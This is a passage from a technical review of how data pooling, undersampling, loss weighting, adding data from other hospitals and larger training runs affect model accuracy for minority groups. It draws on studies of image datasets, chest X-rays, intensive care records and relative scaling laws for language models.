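| Two lung conditions in X-rays | male / female | 1.89 points |
| Income from census data | female / male | 0.98 points |

The gains that Chari and colleagues report are probably overstated. Each gain is the difference between the best of several mixes and training on the easier group alone, and some mix will often come out ahead by chance. If four mixes were exactly as good as using no minority data, at least one would beat it in 80% of trials. Chari and colleagues found a gain in 23 of 27 trials, or 85%. They also recorded each run's accuracy as its best test result at any point during training. For the first task, the paper's text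 gives a gain of about 1.5 points at a 10% minority share, about twice the figure in its table.

The averages are better evidence than the trial counts. Accuracy for the easier group eventually fell as the other group's share grew, as the theory predicts. As a check, Chari and colleagues trained a model to tell male chickens from female ones and added human faces to the training data. Because the two groups have so little in common, accuracy on the chickens fell without ever rising.

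### Partial pooling

A developer does not have to choose between full pooling and complete separation. In the two-average example, the prediction for the minority can be a weighted mix of the two groups' averages. The best weight on the majority's average is

(s²/n_A) / (s²/n_A + s²/n_B + D²)

With 100 minority records, unlimited majority data and D = 0.2, the weight is 20% and the minority's excess error is 0.008, compared with 0.010 for minority data alone and 0.040 for full pooling. With this weight, adding majority data never harms the minority. De Silva and colleagues found the same in their image experiments when they knew which examples came from the other population and weighted the two losses appropriately. When they did not know, standard measures such as pretraining and data augmentation failed to prevent the harm.

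The best weight depends on D, which the developer has to estimate, partly from the same few minority records. *Data enriched linear regression* (2013) compares several ways to combine a small sample with a large, possibly biased one. When the bias was small, pooling did almost as well as a method that knew the bias exactly, but its error grew without limit as the bias increased. *Shrinkage* is a compromise that moves the small sample's estimate part of the way towards the large sample's, but in the simulations with only two coefficients to estimate, the shrinkage method used only the small sample.

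Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine a small randomised trial with a large observational study that may be biased. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes an earlier result that pooling makes the estimate more precise if the bias is known to be small compared with the trial's own sampling error. The same result shows that if nothing is known about the bias, no method can guarantee valid confidence intervals that are narrower than the trial's own by more than a constant factor.

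## Why can discarding majority examples help the minority?

A model shared by two groups can be inaccurate for the minority because it is too simple to fit both, but a very large model can be inaccurate for the minority too. An *overparameterised* model has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, yet it may still misclassify most new people from a small group. Developers can respond with *importance weighting*, which gives examples from under-represented groups more weight in the training loss, or with *undersampling*, which discards examples from larger groups until the groups are balanced. Weighting keeps all the data, but undersampling often works much better for overparameterised models.

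### Spurious correlations in two image datasets

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds for most training examples but fails for some groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two datasets with spurious correlations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to recognise blond hair. Blond women far outnumber blond men, so a model can use signs of gender as a substitute for hair colour. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds placed on separate backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Each combination of label and gender in CelebA, or label and background in Waterbirds, is a group. Blond men and waterbirds on land each make up about 1% of their respective training sets.

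The researchers trained models of many sizes, both with ERM and with weights that gave every group the same total influence. The table shows worst-group error on test images.

| Training method | Model size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | all sizes | over 50% | about 44% |
| Importance weighting | best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Importance weighting | large models that fit every example | up to over 60% | 42.4% or more |

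The best small models still misclassified 12% and 18% of the training examples in their worst group. Larger models classified those examples correctly and had lower average test error, but they had higher test error on their worst group.

With undersampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error. On CelebA, balancing the groups left only 3.4% of the images, about 5,500 out of 162,770. A large model trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small weighted model. However, undersampling reduced accuracy on the larger groups, as a large model trained with ERM on all the images had an average error of 4.6%.

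### Why weights lose their effect

If a model makes no training mistakes, giving mistakes more weight has no effect. The losses that developers minimise in practice never reach exactly zero, but the result is similar. With the logistic loss, the loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−S × m), where m is its distance from the decision boundary and S is the overall size of the model's coefficients. Multiplying this loss by 19 has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by 2.9/S, because log 19 is about 2.9. Once every example is on the correct side, training keeps lowering the loss by increasing S, so 2.9/S shrinks towards zero.

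With or without weights, a linear model therefore ends up as the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Group DRO has the same weakness, since every group's training loss approaches zero. Undersampling, however, can change the boundary by removing some of the examples that determine it.

Weights regain their effect if something stops the model from fitting every example. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty on large coefficients lowered the worst-group error of large models trained with weights, but raised their average error. The same penalty did not help models trained with ERM.

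### Memorising the fewest examples

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a large model uses the background instead of the bird because training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. A *core feature*, such as the bird's shape, reflects the label itself, while a *spurious feature*, such as the background, reflects only the attribute linked to the label. Suppose the background is always clear, but the shape is blurred enough to give the wrong answer for 16% of images. A model that relies on one of these features has to memorise every image for which that feature gives the wrong answer.

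| Training set | Images to memorise when using the background | Images to memorise when using the shape |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 50 | about 160 |
| 50 majority, 50 minority | 50 | about 16 |

A model can fit the training set perfectly using either the background or the shape, but only the solution based on shape works for new minority images. Using the background takes less memorising with all the data, but using the shape takes less after undersampling.

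To make memorising precise, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features. The noise patterns of different examples barely overlap, so the model can correct its prediction for one example by using that example's noise, without affecting any other. Each correction adds to the sum of the squared coefficients. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that fits every example by a fixed margin with the smallest such sum. For suitable constants a, b and c, and with high probability,

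smallest sum using only the spurious feature ≤ a + b × (number of minority examples)
any sum using only the core feature ≥ c × (number of all examples)

If the minority is small enough, the spurious feature gives the smaller sum. Their theorem states that the worst-group error is then at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing, while a weighted model without noise features can have an error below 1/4. The proof assumes that at most one in 2,001 examples comes from the minority, a far smaller share than in the image datasets.

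Their simulations show the effect with a milder imbalance. With 3,000 examples, of which 10% came from the minority, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models did best when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious features with noise. Large models did worse than small ones only if the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features.

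Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that models may rely on real spurious features because they are simpler to learn rather than less noisy. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure the effect of simplicity in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty makes the model depend more on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty for average accuracy will therefore not minimise that dependence. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite effect for strong penalties combined with weights, so regularisation has no single effect on spurious correlations.

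### When discarding data costs little

The memorising argument does not show how much accuracy the examples discarded by undersampling could have added. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove that in some cases they could have added very little. They consider a test population with equal numbers from two groups and a single feature between 0 and 1. The groups differ only in how the feature is distributed. In both, the chance of a positive label depends on the feature in the same way, and it never changes by more than the feature does. The *overlap* τ is one minus the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions, so it is 0 if the groups share no feature values and 1 if the distributions are identical.

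For any learning method, there is a population of this kind on which

expected excess error ≥ 1/200 × [(2 − τ) × n_min + τ × n_maj]^(−1/3)

where n_min and n_maj are the numbers of minority and majority examples. The quantity in brackets acts as an effective sample size. The table gives its value for 500 minority and 9,500 majority examples.

| Overlap | Effective sample size | Lower bound, relative to no overlap |
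|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1,090 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 57% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 46% |

When the groups overlap little, 9,500 majority examples help the minority hardly more than 500 would. If one group's values are all below 0.5 and the other's are all above it, majority examples provide almost no information about the minority's range.

A simple method that uses only balanced data has an excess error of order n_min^(−1/3), regardless of the overlap. It divides the range of the feature into K bins and predicts the more common label in each. With n examples, the label shares in a bin are off by about √(K/n) by chance, and the true probability can vary by up to 1/K within a bin. These two errors are equal when K = n^(1/3), which gives the n_min^(−1/3) rate. At this rate, halving the error takes eight times as many minority examples.

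If the overlap is well below n_min/n_maj (about 5% in the example), no method can beat undersampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With more overlap, the lower bound on error falls below what undersampling achieves, so a method that uses all the data may do better. When the imbalance is between the two labels instead of between groups, Chatterji and colleagues find that the bound is of order n_min^(−1/3) even with unlimited majority data. Even a developer who knew exactly what healthy patients' scans look like could not classify an ambiguous scan without knowing how often sick patients have scans like it.

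The bounds are useful only for showing how error scales, because their constants make the values tiny. With no overlap, the lower bound in the example is 0.05 percentage points. The bounds also assume only that the label probabilities are smooth. With more structure, such as one straight line that describes both groups, majority data can help the minority even where the groups do not overlap. The theorem shows only that discarding data need not increase error much, not that keeping it does harm.

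In an experiment, Chatterji and colleagues started with 2,500 cat and 500 dog images and trained weighted neural networks to tell them apart. Adding dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. They also collected published results on worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Undersampling | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
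| Waterbirds | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| CelebA | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Civil Comments | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 68.9% | 78.0% |

MultiNLI is the clear exception. Its task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the spurious feature is a negation in the second sentence. Most of what a model must learn about language probably applies with or without a negation, so the discarded pairs would have helped with every group.

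### How majority data move the boundary

Keeping all the majority examples can harm the minority even when there are few features and little room for memorising. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) begins with two classes and one feature. The maximum-margin boundary is then halfway between the majority example nearest the minority and the minority example nearest the majority. Only these two extreme examples affect the boundary, and a larger sample usually contains a more extreme one.

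Suppose both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with the majority centred at −4 and the minority at +4. A boundary at zero minimises worst-group error. The table shows where the boundary lies with 100 minority examples if the extremes take their average values.

| Majority examples | Distance of the most extreme one from its centre | Boundary | Minority errors per million |
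|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.37 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.67 | 440 |

Adding majority examples moves the boundary towards the minority, even though the new examples come from the same population as the old ones. Undersampling to 100 examples of each class moves the boundary back to zero on average. If the data have a hard edge instead of a tail, as in a uniform distribution, 100 examples already come close to the edge. More majority data then hardly move the boundary, so undersampling doesn't bring this benefit.

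When the imbalance is between groups within each class, the extra majority examples tilt the boundary towards the spurious feature rather than shift the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this for cases where the most extreme majority examples lie further out than the most extreme minority examples by more than about twice the distance that the spurious feature shifts each group. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, all normally distributed, this condition holds only if the feature shifts each group by at most about 0.67 standard deviations. Their proof therefore covers fairly weak spurious features, while Sagawa and colleagues' explanation requires strong ones.

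The theory also requires the classes to be far enough apart for a line to separate every training example, which is why the errors in the table are so small. To test for a similar effect on real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned a neural network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they summarised each image by just four numbers. A last layer with four inputs cannot memorise thousands of images, so undersampling can help even when that layer does not memorise them. But they compared undersampling only with unweighted ERM, so weighting the examples might have worked equally well.

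### When weights work after all

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this kind of retraining when the last layer cannot separate the data, and find that weights do work. They analyse two classes with normally distributed features and a squared loss. The usual weight on the minority class is the ratio of the class sizes. For equal error in both classes, the weight should instead be

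r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

where r is that ratio, π is the minority's share and δ is the number of features per training example. With 1,000 examples, 200 features and a minority share of 20%, the weight rises from 4 to 7. If each class's centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint, their formulas give these errors:

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
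| Undersampling to 200 of each class | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Weight of 7 on the minority | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Undersampling equalises the errors here almost entirely by raising the majority's error, because 400 examples are too few to estimate 200 coefficients well. Weighting keeps the information in the 600 examples that undersampling discards.

The formula applies only if δ is below 2π, meaning there are fewer features than twice the number of minority examples. Beyond that point, no finite weight makes the errors equal. Weighting therefore works well when data are plentiful, requires larger weights as the number of features grows, and eventually fails. In experiments with face images, Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that the best weight was larger when there were fewer examples.

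### Fine-tuning and the structure of the groups

Developers often do not know which group each example belongs to, so they balance the classes instead of the groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image and language models in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) and found that undersampling by class can help or hurt, depending on which classes contain the small groups.

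On CelebA, the only very small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Undersampling the larger class kept all of them and increased their share of the data, and worst-group accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, one small group, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Balancing the classes cut the number of landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which discarded about 70% of those on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

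LaBonte and colleagues tried two ways to balance the classes while keeping all the data. One was *upsampling*, which draws examples from the smaller class more often, and the other was giving that class more weight. On CelebA and Civil Comments, both methods raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it collapsed as training continued and ended no higher than without balancing. They think the models overfitted the few minority examples in the smaller class after training on them repeatedly. The researchers trained on CelebA for about three times the usual number of steps, and stopping at the right time appeared to prevent the collapse.

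A compromise is to discard only part of the larger class and upsample the smaller one to make up the difference. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues reduced the imbalance to 2 to 1 before upsampling and reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, slightly more than the 79.9% from upsampling alone. A 3 to 1 ratio worked best on Civil Comments, while full undersampling was best on CelebA, at 74.1%.

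In these experiments, the effect of model size on minorities also depended on how the classes were balanced. With a suitable method, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, even among models that fitted every training example. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that larger models helped the worst group once the data was undersampled.

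### Bias amplification

Balancing the groups does not always prevent a shared model from widening the gap between them. *Bias amplification* occurs when this ratio is above 1:

amplification = gap under one shared model / gap under separate models

As the previous section's example showed, the ratio can exceed 1 even when both groups gain from sharing a model.

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that training on two groups together can widen the accuracy gap between them, even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation. They combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. A neural network trained on both eventually fitted every training image but learned the easy images much faster. The gap in test accuracy peaked early in training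 and remained wider than the gap between networks trained separately on each task. Undersampling cannot remove a gap like this because the groups are already the same size.

Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for each group's expected test error in ridge regression on *random features*. These features are random combinations of the original inputs, and their number stands for the size of a neural network. The formulas show how the gap depends on model size, the number of inputs and the strength of the penalty.

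In their examples with equal groups, a model with more parameters than training examples usually amplified the gap, while one with fewer usually reduced it. Weakening the penalty, which has much the same effect as training for longer, strengthened both tendencies until they levelled off. Amplification was especially large when the number of inputs was close to the number of examples. When the number of parameters was close to the number of examples, weakening the penalty or training for longer made the shared model first narrow the gap and then widen it, so an intermediate penalty or training time was best.

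They also consider features that vary only in the minority. In some of these cases, the minority's error stayed above the majority's however large the model became. This is probably because majority records contain no information about such features, so the model can learn about them only from minority records, and making the model larger does not add more of those.

Training one model on both groups can also narrow the gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong training label. Networks trained separately on each colour differed considerably in error, but a single network trained on both did about equally well on each because it could learn from the cleaner red labels. Their theory assumes roughly normally distributed data and a network without the nonlinear steps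 that real networks use, so it is better at predicting which patterns are possible than how large a particular gap will be.

### Training time and minority features

A small group's error also depends on when training stops. As the previous section described, gradient descent first moves towards a model that suits the majority. Bachoc and colleagues call such a model a *stereotypical predictor*, and the nearby model that fits all the data a *representative predictor*. They prove that moving from one distance to a smaller distance from the representative predictor takes at least

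(1/Λ) × log(starting distance / remaining distance)

where Λ is the greatest curvature of the loss in the region that training passes through. Strong imbalance puts the two predictors close together, so a path that first reaches the stereotypical one has to cover nearly the whole distance before it begins to learn what is specific to the minority.

Their simplest example has one parameter x, a majority loss of x²/2 and a minority loss of δ(x − c)²/2, where a small δ represents a small minority. The stereotypical predictor is x = 0. Starting from x = −2c with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent reaches x = 0 in about 525 steps if δ is 0.01, and 990 steps if δ is 0.0001. Covering 90% of the remaining distance to the minimum of the combined loss then takes about 230 more steps in both cases. Making the imbalance a hundred times stronger therefore less than doubles the total number of steps,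 so these bounds alone do not explain very long delays.

The delays in their neural network experiments depended more strongly on the imbalance. They reduced one of the ten classes in an image dataset, left 5,000 images in each of the others, and measured how much longer training accuracy took to reach 90% on the small class than overall.

| Images in the small class | Network with 0.5 million parameters | 11 million | 42 million |
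|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450% longer | 292% | 145% |
| 500 | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 4,000 | no delay | no delay | no delay |

If overall accuracy reached 90% after 20 passes through the data, the middle network would need about 78 passes to reach 90% on a class with 50 images. Part of the delay is arithmetic, since a model can misclassify all 50 images and still be right about more than 99% of the dataset. In the US census income data, where the small group was high-earning women, the delay was 416%.

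Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training but warn that spurious correlations may limit the benefit. Most of their measurements are of training accuracy, which a large model can raise by memorising minority examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, long training with upsampling or weighting worsened results for the worst-performing group. More training can help before the model has learned the minority's patterns, but can do harm once the model starts to memorise individual examples. Developers can distinguish these stages only by tracking the minority's error on examples held out from training.

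## What happens when the extra data come from a different source?

Adding records from the same population changes the size of a training set and sometimes its mix of groups. Adding records from a second hospital can also introduce differences in how staff measure and label patients, and therefore in how features relate to outcomes. Researchers call such differences *distribution shift*. Because these changes happen together, a developer who sees a group's accuracy fall can't easily tell which one caused it.

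Differences in record-keeping can even reverse what a model learns. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared intensive care patients in Dresden with those in MIMIC-IV, a large US database. Models trained on the US data linked a low concentration of inhaled oxygen to a higher risk of death, while those trained on the Dresden data linked it to a lower risk. The likely reason is that Dresden records 21% oxygen, the level in room air, for patients not on a ventilator.

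### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the effect of adding data from a second hospital, using four chest X-ray datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding". For each of the 108 combinations of starting dataset, added dataset and label, they trained neural networks with and without the added data and tested them on images from both hospitals. They defined worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy among four groups: people with and without the condition at each hospital. The study therefore does not show how the added data affect accuracy for women or ethnic minorities.

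Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though the test included images from that hospital. When the researchers randomly discarded images to keep the training set at its original size, the share rose to 51%, so the larger sample had offset some of the harm.

The result depended on the added dataset. Adding NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, compared with 33% for MIMIC images. Most diseases are rarer in the NIH data. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 1.3% of NIH images and 6.8% of MIMIC images. For most diseases, results were worse when the disease was rarer in the added dataset than in the original.

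### How models use the hospital

Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a spurious correlation that pooling creates. If one hospital has a higher disease rate, a model can improve its average accuracy by recognising where an image comes from and adjusting its prediction to that hospital's rate. The odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high in MIMIC as in NIH. A model that adjusts for this difference gives an NIH patient the same score as a MIMIC patient only if the evidence for pneumonia is 5.5 times as strong. It therefore becomes more likely to miss sick patients at NIH and to raise false alarms about healthy patients at MIMIC.

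Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the networks' training data. The same representations predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy. A network trained to identify which of four hospitals an image came from was right 73% of the time when given a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

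The changes in accuracy fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. But a low disease rate in the added data can also do harm without the model recognizing hospitals, by lowering everyone's scores so that fewer sick patients reach the decision threshold. Worst-group accuracy was already very low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, so some of the losses may reflect a badly placed threshold.

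An earlier experiment separates these effects by holding the overall disease rate at 5%. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai Hospital and 10,000 from NIH, changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They tested the networks on new patients from both hospitals and on patients from a third source, in Indiana.

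| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai and NIH together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks appeared to perform on data from the training hospitals, but this advantage disappeared on the Indiana data. The drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia.

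Pooled test results can be misleading. With the hospitals' actual pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, a network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as for networks trained on each hospital alone. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave a combined AUC of 0.861.

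The same problem can arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two sets of images apart perfectly. Pneumonia rates were 33% in the emergency department and 41% on the wards.

### Balancing and recalibration

One remedy is to equalise the hospitals' disease rates before training. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images without the condition from the hospital with the lower rate. Balancing improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but training on both hospitals then beat training on one in only 33 of them. It also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discards so much data. For example, matching NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's means discarding about 80% of the NIH images.

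A developer can instead keep all the images and correct the scores after training. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) studied a different shortcut, in which networks used the presence of a chest drain, a treatment for a collapsed lung, to detect the condition. On test images where relying on the drain gave the wrong answer, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating the scores as if the condition were equally common with and without a drain raised the AUC to 0.73. The network had evidently learned to recognise the condition but gave the drain too much weight.

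For a calibrated model, the correction is simple:

adjusted odds = original odds × (odds at the common rate / odds at the group's own rate)

If the same method works for hospitals, adjusting to MIMIC's pneumonia rate would raise an NIH patient's score from 10% to 38%. The method requires knowing each patient's group, which is easy when the group is a hospital. However, the adjusted score no longer estimates the patient's actual risk, which may be lower at NIH.

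### Larger samples against distribution shift

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a trade-off in which adding data from another source enlarges the training set but makes it less like the target population. They prove that adding a source moves the training data further from the target if the source is sufficiently far from it. This raises an upper bound on the error, but not necessarily the error itself.

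They tested the trade-off with records from 12 hospitals in eICU, a US intensive care database. They trained three kinds of model (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences) to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 patients per hospital for training and 400 for testing. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443's records raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

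To choose sources in advance, Shen and colleagues measure how easily a simple classifier can tell two hospitals' records apart. Their score is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct hospital. A score near 0.5 means the hospitals are similar, and a score near 1 means they are very different. They also estimate *KL divergence* by averaging log(s / (1 − s)), where s is that probability for each record. This estimate is zero if s is always 0.5 and about 2.2 if s is always 0.9. Samples of 100 records gave nearly the same distances as samples of 2,000, so a developer could compare sources before paying for full access.

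The score is only a rough guide. When a model trained at one hospital was used at another, the score's correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race or death rates had no significant correlation with the change. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

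Adding data from similar hospitals did not reliably improve accuracy for the worst-served racial group. Data from the three most similar hospitals raised the lowest group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. The drop at hospital 199 could easily be due to chance, because its patients are 96% white and a test sample of 400 would include only about seven Black patients.

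The value of outside data also depends on how much local data a hospital has. Bohlen and colleagues added 55,832 US patients to Dresden samples of different sizes to find how many local patients were needed before Dresden data alone gave a higher AUC for predicting deaths than the combined data. The number was about 500 for logistic regression, 1,250 for a moderately flexible additive model and 4,250 for boosted trees. Flexible models need more data, so outside records help them even when the local sample is fairly large. These results are for all patients together, and the numbers could be quite different for a small group.

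Adding a source can also make little difference. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, pooled records from two Dutch intensive care units and found that accuracy at those hospitals stayed almost the same. At a third hospital, the pooled model did slightly better than models from either hospital alone, but it overestimated risk for heart surgery patients, predicting that 6.8% would die or return to intensive care within a week when 2.2% did.

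### Ethnic groups in intensive care

In the study described earlier, Tan and colleagues looked directly at ethnic groups, using data from 12 eICU hospitals and the same three kinds of model as Shen and colleagues. They pooled whole samples from two hospitals, and also tried adding only one ethnic group's patients from the second hospital to the first hospital's data. In MIMIC-IV, they treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources.

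Overall accuracy often rose while accuracy for a group fell. At hospital 458, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At hospital 167, every addition raised overall AUC but lowered it for Black patients. Adding more data from the same hospital generally helped, but was usually not the best choice.

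Tan and colleagues do not report how often additions helped or hurt across the eICU hospitals, but the changes in their MIMIC-IV results can be counted. Combining each admission type with each of the others gives 30 changes in accuracy across five ethnic groups. Accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in eight cases, fell by at least that much in five and changed by less in the other 17. These five losses were all for Black or Hispanic patients. The largest, 4.2 points for Black patients with urgent admissions, is weak evidence because the database has only 17 such patients.

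### Selection rules that failed

Three plausible rules for choosing a source did not reliably improve accuracy for a chosen group:

- choose the source where the group makes up the largest share of patients
- choose the source with the most patients from the group
- choose the source whose patients from the group most resemble those at the target hospital.

None of these three was significantly related to accuracy in eICU for logistic regression or boosted trees. For the LSTM, all three were related to accuracy for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups. Noise may partly explain the missing relationships, since measuring accuracy on a handful of patients can hide a real one.

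The MIMIC-IV check of the first two rules seems to contain an error, because it matches each group's share and number of patients with a different group's change in accuracy. With the groups matched correctly, the correlation between a group's share and its accuracy ranges from −0.46 for "other" patients to 0.81 for Asian patients. The first rule is therefore still unreliable, but the results don't show that it never works.

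Tan and colleagues propose choosing the source that most reduces the group's mean discrepancy, the gap between predicted and actual rates described earlier. This requires training a model with each candidate source and testing it on labelled patients from the group. A developer with those models and labels could instead compare the group's accuracy directly.

### Choosing data or calibrating afterwards

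They also compared the choice of source with calibrating the model's scores after training. They calibrated the scores with *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, using 200 held-out patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy in eICU, in percentage points, without and with calibration.

| Added source | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
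|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing good data matters more than calibration and that combining the two generally works best. For the first conclusion, they compared the best source without calibration to the worst source with calibration, which strongly favours choosing data. They also picked the best source after seeing the test results, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

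The paper's text also states that calibration improved the worst outcomes, but in the table it did so only for white patients and made the worst outcome worse for the other two groups. This may be because the same curve applies to everyone, and a group that makes up 5% of the patients would contribute only about 10 of the 200 records used to fit it.

### Beyond hospitals

All three main studies found that adding a source can improve overall results while worsening them for some patients, or can fail to help even when it makes the training data more like the test data. But these are not three independent tests, because the two intensive care studies share two authors and use the same database. The X-ray study tests models on data from both hospitals, while the intensive care studies test them on data from the original hospital. All three mostly use simple pooling, without a separate intercept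 for each source or a lower weight on outside records, so their results do not show how well partial pooling would work.

Pooling may be more useful for models that will be deployed somewhere new. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* reports that models trained on several groups of patients did better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group.

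The hospital shortcut can arise in other fields if the source can be identified from the data and outcome rates differ between sources. Microscope images of tissue meet the first condition. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large models and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from their representations than the type of cancer. Misclassified cancers tended to be mistaken for other cancers from the same centre.

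Shen and colleagues also tested the trade-off outside medicine, using census data to predict income in South Dakota. Adding data on 12,000 people from California to data on 4,000 from South Dakota lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of five kinds of model, with similar drops for the worst-served racial group. The fifth kind, a form of boosted trees, was largely unaffected. Distance from South Dakota was a poor guide to which states' data would help, since data from Louisiana were as useful as a mixture from nearby states.

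## Do larger training runs close the gaps between groups in language models?

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers have improved such models mainly by training larger ones on more text, usually from many sources and languages. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, which falls as the model gives more probability to the text that comes next. *Scaling laws* describe how this loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training text or the *compute* (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Most of these laws describe the average loss over all the test text, so a group that supplies little of that text can fall behind while the average improves.

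### The ratio of two groups' losses

Suppose 95% of the test text is in one dialect and 5% in another. Suppose also that the majority dialect's loss falls as compute^(−0.05) and the minority's as compute^(−0.04).

| Training compute (operations) | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | Minority's loss / majority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 1.005 | 1.10 |
| 10^19 | 0.891 | 1.003 | 0.897 | 1.13 |
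| 10^20 | 0.794 | 0.915 | 0.800 | 1.15 |

The average falls by a fifth and both dialects improve, but the minority goes from 10% behind to 15% behind. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe such changes with a *relative scaling law*:

minority's loss / majority's loss = γ × compute^Δ

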